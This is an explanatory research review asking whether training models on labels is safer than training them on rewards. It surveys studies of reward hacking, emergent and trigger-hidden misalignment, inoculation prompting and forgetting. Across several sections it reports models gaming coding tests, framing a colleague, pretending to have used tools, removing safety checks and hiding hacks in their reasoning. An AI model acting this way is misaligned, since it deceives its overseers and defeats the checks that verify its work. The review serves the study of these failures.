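The main reason to think labels are safer is that they show the target behavior in advance, so the learner doesn't search for unforeseen ways to score. In the boat race, agents trained on rewards learned to step on and off one arrow, which nobody would have labeled as the correct move. Some people think the difference is mostly notation, since a dataset and a loss define a reward. Others think safety depends instead on who generates the training data, what the score measures and how far training moves the model. Most of the experiments fit this last view. Labels do keep a model from finding bad behavior by trial and error, but there is little evidence that bad behavior spreads less when a model learns it from labels.

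### A difference of notation

In Arbital's *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes calling both training on labels and training on rewards "reinforcement learning". He wanted a term for all learning from concrete feedback, such as prediction accuracy or the score in a game, and had been calling it "supervised", a very unusual usage that he describes as probably a mistake. The key assumption of the broader category is that the algorithm receives its objective as numbers. Supervised learning qualifies because the data distribution and the loss define the rewards. The environment is whatever process computes the rewards and observations, such as a board game or a human reviewer. Even forming an internal representation can count as an action.

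If this is right, a safety argument can't rest only on whether training is called supervised learning or reinforcement learning. A developer who trains the digit classifier to maximize ln p instead of minimizing −ln p gets the same classifier. The earlier derivation also showed that supervised fine-tuning can be written in policy-gradient form.

But Christiano's essay does distinguish the two kinds of training. It treats supervised learning as an important special case, in which the information the algorithm receives doesn't depend on its behavior, so the algorithm doesn't need to explore and developers can reuse the data. A model that learns from its own attempts lacks this property, whether its feedback is called a label or a reward. So the essay supports describing both kinds of training in the same terms, but it doesn't imply that labels and rewards are equally safe.

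### The case for labels

Suppose a developer wants a model that writes correct programs. To train it on labels, the developer collects finished programs, reads as many as time allows, and trains the model to reproduce them. If the developer instead writes tests and rewards the model for passing them, training reinforces any program that passes, including one that merely recognizes the test inputs.

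Training on labels and training on rewards differ most when the bad behavior is rare. If a model cheats once in 10,000 attempts, a reward-based run with a million attempts will contain about 100 cheats. When the problems are hard and honest attempts usually fail, those cheats earn a large share of the early rewards, and the model starts to cheat more often. A model trained on vetted solutions has no cheats in its training set to learn from.

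Designers also find it hard to write a reward function that captures what they intend. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix things people want for their own sake with things they want only as a means. For example, a delivery robot rewarded for recharging as well as for delivering might stay at the charger instead of making deliveries. Labels can contain the same confusion, but a robot that copies a sensible operator has no incentive to recharge more often than the operator did.

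Training on labels protects less when the labels come from a scoring process. If a developer has a model write many programs, keeps those that pass the tests and fine-tunes on them, any programs that passed by cheating become labels. The search for high-scoring outputs then happens before the supervised step, as it did when chatbot responses became training examples based on user ratings.

### What does a reward make a model want?

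Another worry about rewards is that a capable model will come to pursue reward for its own sake and try to seize control of whatever produces it. Alex Turner disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it would reliably choose reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. Turner argues that training methods that adjust a policy directly from rewards, without planning through a model of the world, won't generally produce such agents.

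In a policy-gradient update, the reward multiplies the change to the parameters, but the network needn't represent the reward. In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the robot network's existing responses to trash and cans. Later the robot learns what the button does. Nothing in its training has reinforced thoughts of pursuing button presses, so it has no obvious motive to press the button. If it cares about putting trash away, it has a motive not to, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead.

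One objection is that training selects for policies that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object, training favors agents that go to red objects as much as agents that go to the goal. The CoinRun agents, for example, earned their rewards from coins but learned to go right. So reward-seeking isn't guaranteed, but the training data can't rule it out either. Turner also concedes that varied training could favor reward-seeking, because a thought about reward could help with both mazes and sonnets, while a thought about mazes helps only with mazes.

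The choice of algorithm matters too. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted online, reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. For instance, an agent that plans by predicting each option's reward chooses options for their predicted reward. Turner accepts that AIXI is a reward maximizer but doesn't expect real systems to approach it.

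Pretraining creates a larger gap in the argument. Turner writes that an agent would most directly come to optimize reward by making some decisions because of reward and then having training reinforce them. A language model has read about rewards before its reinforcement learning starts, so it could make such decisions from the beginning. Turner said in the essay that the effect of pretraining still needed analysis.

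Even if Turner is right about motives, a model can do harm without seeking reward. For example, one that recognizes test inputs out of habit will still produce broken programs.

Turner says that a similar lesson applies to losses, which also change the parameters without giving the model a desire for low loss. Fine-tuning on a text strengthens whatever in the network makes that text more likely, and the text doesn't determine what that is. Turner's argument therefore weakens one reason for fearing rewards, but also a reason for trusting labels, because a label specifies the desired output for one input and not the disposition that will produce outputs for others.

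### Narrow labels, broad misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an example of this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. This is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the rate of malicious answers as 20 percent on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for showing interesting behavior, and 6 percent on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

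Insecure code alone wasn't enough to produce this effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that Betley's group didn't see it when users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The answers were still insecure, but giving them no longer betrayed the user.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. Their explanation, which fits Turner's point about losses, is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and acting more like a bad one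 makes insecure code more likely, which lowers the loss. Training therefore strengthens that character, and the model also takes on the character's other behavior.

Wang's group also found emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. For health advice, a dataset with a quarter of its answers subtly wrong was enough to cause misalignment. This counts against relying on inspection, because readers are most likely to miss subtle errors. Even someone who spotted every flaw in the code could not have told from those flaws that the model would give malicious answers.

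They then trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with rewards instead of labels. A grader gave higher rewards for inaccurate answers in four of the same subjects, and misalignment rose as training went on. Since a reward carries far less information than a written answer, the researchers suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. The result supports the view that the behavior training favors matters more than whether training uses labels or rewards.

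The one difference was that versions of o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary version, while GPT-4o, which learned from labels, showed no such pattern. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model's initial behavior matters more when it learns from its own outputs. But they compared two different models, so the difference may have another cause.

### Replications and hidden triggers

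Emergent misalignment is less common than the first reports implied. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, training each on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became clearly more misaligned on both of two random seeds. Misalignment also tended to appear late. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, it was absent at step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned 93 percent of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could stop early enough to avoid a statistically significant effect while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned. (A model can of course be somewhat misaligned without the difference reaching significance.)

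The choice of test questions also affects how common the problem seems. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) finds that how close a test question is to the training data in the model's internal representations strongly predicts bad behavior. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show that ordinary tests can badly mislead. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions, but the rate was 25 percent when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Even with only 20 percent insecure code in the mixture, the rate under that prompt was 22 percent.

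In another test, they trained a model on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. The model could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues related to code. Wang's group had reported that 120 examples of secure code cut misalignment to 0.1 percent, but their tests didn't use such cues, so some of the misalignment may have been hidden rather than removed.

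These findings show that supervised training can spread bad behavior well beyond its examples, and that good labels added later may not undo it. But a careful developer wouldn't choose to train on insecure code, so the findings don't show that labels are as risky as rewards in normal use.

### Misalignment from reward hacking

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that misalignment can also spread from cheating learned through rewards. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the procedure. MacDiarmid's team told a model about possible hacks, either in its instructions or through invented documents such as blog posts and news articles. They then trained it with rewards on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments. Models that learned to hack the tasks went on to misbehave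 in unrelated tests.

Telling the model during training that hacking is allowed in these tasks, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, greatly reduced the spread of misalignment, even though the model still learned to hack. A hack then no longer implies that the model is the kind that breaks rules. The rewards and the hacking are the same with or without this instruction, so neither can fully explain the misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports similar results. Misalignment increased when models began to hack, but inoculated models that hacked scored much like models that had never learned to hack. The study also used synthetic documents to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with good behavior. The model defended this belief even in debate, but it still became misaligned.

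Instructions have the same kind of effect on training with labels. In a study cited by Schreiber and Goldstein, inoculation lowered GPT-4.1-mini's misalignment after supervised fine-tuning from about 20 to 3 percent. But some misalignment may remain hidden here too. In Dubiński and colleagues' supervised experiments, it returned when prompts resembled the inoculation, even if they meant the opposite.

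Golechha and his co-authors, at the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated Anthropic's experiment with four open models. Their coding tasks had three loopholes, one of which was to end the program with a signal of success before the tests could fail. When the instructions described the hacks but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to hack in most runs. When only the synthetic documents described the hacks, both Olmo models learned to hack but neither GPT-OSS model did. So a model doesn't always find a loophole by trial and error, even when it has read about it.

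The misalignment was less consistent than the hacking. The worst of the models that had only read the documents misbehaved at an average rate of 12.8 percent across six tests, but nearly 11 of those points came from a single test, in which it framed a colleague 65 percent of the time. Inoculation didn't clearly help. In the smaller Olmo model, the worst results on two of the tests came from runs with inoculating instructions.

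Golechha and colleagues found that training on the synthetic documents raised misalignment in the larger Olmo and GPT-OSS models before any reinforcement learning began. That stage was ordinary next-token prediction, so labels caused some of the harm in a pipeline that people usually cite as evidence about rewards. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger Olmo model on insecure code, which raised its average misalignment score by about 4 percentage points. Models of the same size that learned to hack through rewards averaged around 6 percent, but that figure includes any misalignment present before training, so it doesn't show that rewards did more damage.

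Wang and colleagues came closer to comparing labels and rewards for the same kind of cheating. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that tampered with tests or hardcoded answers. A model in the o3-mini family learned through reinforcement learning to hack tests about 80 percent of the time. Both scored 0 percent on the group's main misalignment test. But compared with models that hadn't learned to cheat, both more often pretended to have used tools they lacked and removed safety checks that got in the way of a task. GPT-4o also invented more facts about events after its training data ended, while the o3-mini model didn't. So learning to cheat had similar side effects with labels and with rewards, though the comparison again involved two different models.

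The evidence on reward hacking supports the case for labels in one respect, since a model that only copies honest programs has no chance to discover a hack. Once a model has learned to cheat, the instructions it received during training seem to affect how far the cheating spreads at least as much as the type of feedback does.

### How far training moves a model

Training can also do harm by erasing useful behavior. A model that learned to refuse dangerous requests may stop refusing them after a developer trains it on arithmetic. Reinforcement learning has often looked safer than supervised fine-tuning in this respect.

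In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task and tested them on others, including two safety datasets. The labels for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) were correct answers from a larger model. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, used a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a negative loss means a slight improvement.

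| Model and new task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
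| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The averages combine safety with other abilities, so they don't show how much of the decline was in safety. They also don't show that labels caused the decline. Chen and colleagues had a model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on them with the ordinary supervised loss. Forgetting was then mild or absent, and accuracy on the new task matched or beat that of the usual SFT. Answers that the model had written only once, before training, weren't enough to protect the old abilities. The protection came from keeping the data close to on-policy, meaning that the current model or a recent version of it had produced them.

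Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose a reason, which they tested on handwritten digits. They trained a small network on digits and on pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. In this task, any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, and likewise for odd ones. Many different classifiers can therefore be perfect. The question is how far each of them is from the original, which the researchers measured with the KL divergence:

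KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y)).

The divergence is 0 if the distributions p and q are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose that for an image of an 8, the original network gives probability 0.5 to 8, 0.2 to 6, 0.1 to 4 and 0.2 to the odd digits together. The closest distribution with perfect accuracy drops the odd digits and scales up the rest, to 0.625 for 8, 0.25 for 6 and 0.125 for 4. Its divergence from the original is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. Training on a dataset that labels every such image "4" also leads to perfect accuracy, but the divergence is ln 10, or 2.3.

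Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a policy gradient with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the perfect policy closest to the original model. It reweights answers that the model already gives, whereas training on labels can move the model toward any distribution of answers. In the digit experiment, the divergence from the original network on the new task explained 96 percent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. (They measured the divergence with p and q swapped relative to the theorem. The theorem's version explained 93 percent.) In their language model experiments, the figure was 71 percent.

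They then built labels with the smallest possible divergence, and a network trained on those forgot less than the one trained with rewards. When they instead used labels produced by a network that had learned from rewards, supervised training did as well as reinforcement learning. Both results support the view that how much a model forgets depends on the data, not the type of feedback. Chen and colleagues agree that on-policy data is important, but found that the link between divergence and forgetting didn't always hold in their experiments.

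The same idea helps explain an odd result from OpenAI. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless text written by people, it began to give incoherent and sometimes misaligned answers after only 5 to 10 steps. The problem shrank when GPT-4o first rewrote the training answers, often so lightly that the changes were hard to see. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) turns this approach into a method that keeps the supervised loss and uses sampling to make the training data more like the model's own outputs.

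Staying close to the starting model is safe only if that model is safe, which qualifies Chen and colleagues' claim that on-policy data is "safer to learn from". On-policy training can also move a model in a bad direction. In the small run from Google's Gemini 4 Argon report, where training put direct pressure on written reasoning, the model left a larger share of its hacks unmentioned. Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation on examples the model had produced itself. Trigger prompts still brought out some misalignment, though they tended to bring out less than after training on examples from elsewhere.

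*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found the opposite pattern when the feedback came from a misaligned teacher model. A student model trained on seemingly harmless material, either by imitating the teacher's answers or by writing its own and having the teacher score each token. More misalignment passed to the student when it wrote the answers itself. The scores may have carried more information about the teacher than finished answers did, so this isn't a clean test of on-policy data. But it does show that training a model on its own outputs doesn't protect it if a misaligned model scores them.

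### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments isolates how training on labels rather than rewards affects misalignment. Wang's group compared the two in different models. Golechha's group used both on the same family of models, but to teach different bad behavior. Chen's and Shenfeld's groups closely compared how much each method causes forgetting, but didn't teach the models anything harmful. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* used only supervised training on other models' outputs and left reinforcement learning to future work.

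A fair test would train three copies of one model. The first would learn through rewards to hack coding tests, and the researchers would save every response with its order and score. The second would learn from those saved hacks as labels, with the same instructions, until it cheated as often as the first. The third would learn from another model's hacks, to separate the effect of labels from that of unfamiliar data. The researchers would then run all three through the same misalignment tests, with and without cues from the training tasks, and measure how far each had moved from the original model.

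If the first two copies were equally misaligned, the responses would be enough to explain the spread, and it would make little difference whether a model found them by search or received them as labels. If the first copy, which was trained on rewards, were worse, the likely cause would be that it learned from failed attempts and the second copy didn't, or that its own behavior gradually changed the data it saw next. Shenfeld and colleagues have already run the supervised half of this design to study forgetting, by training on the outputs of a model that had learned from rewards.
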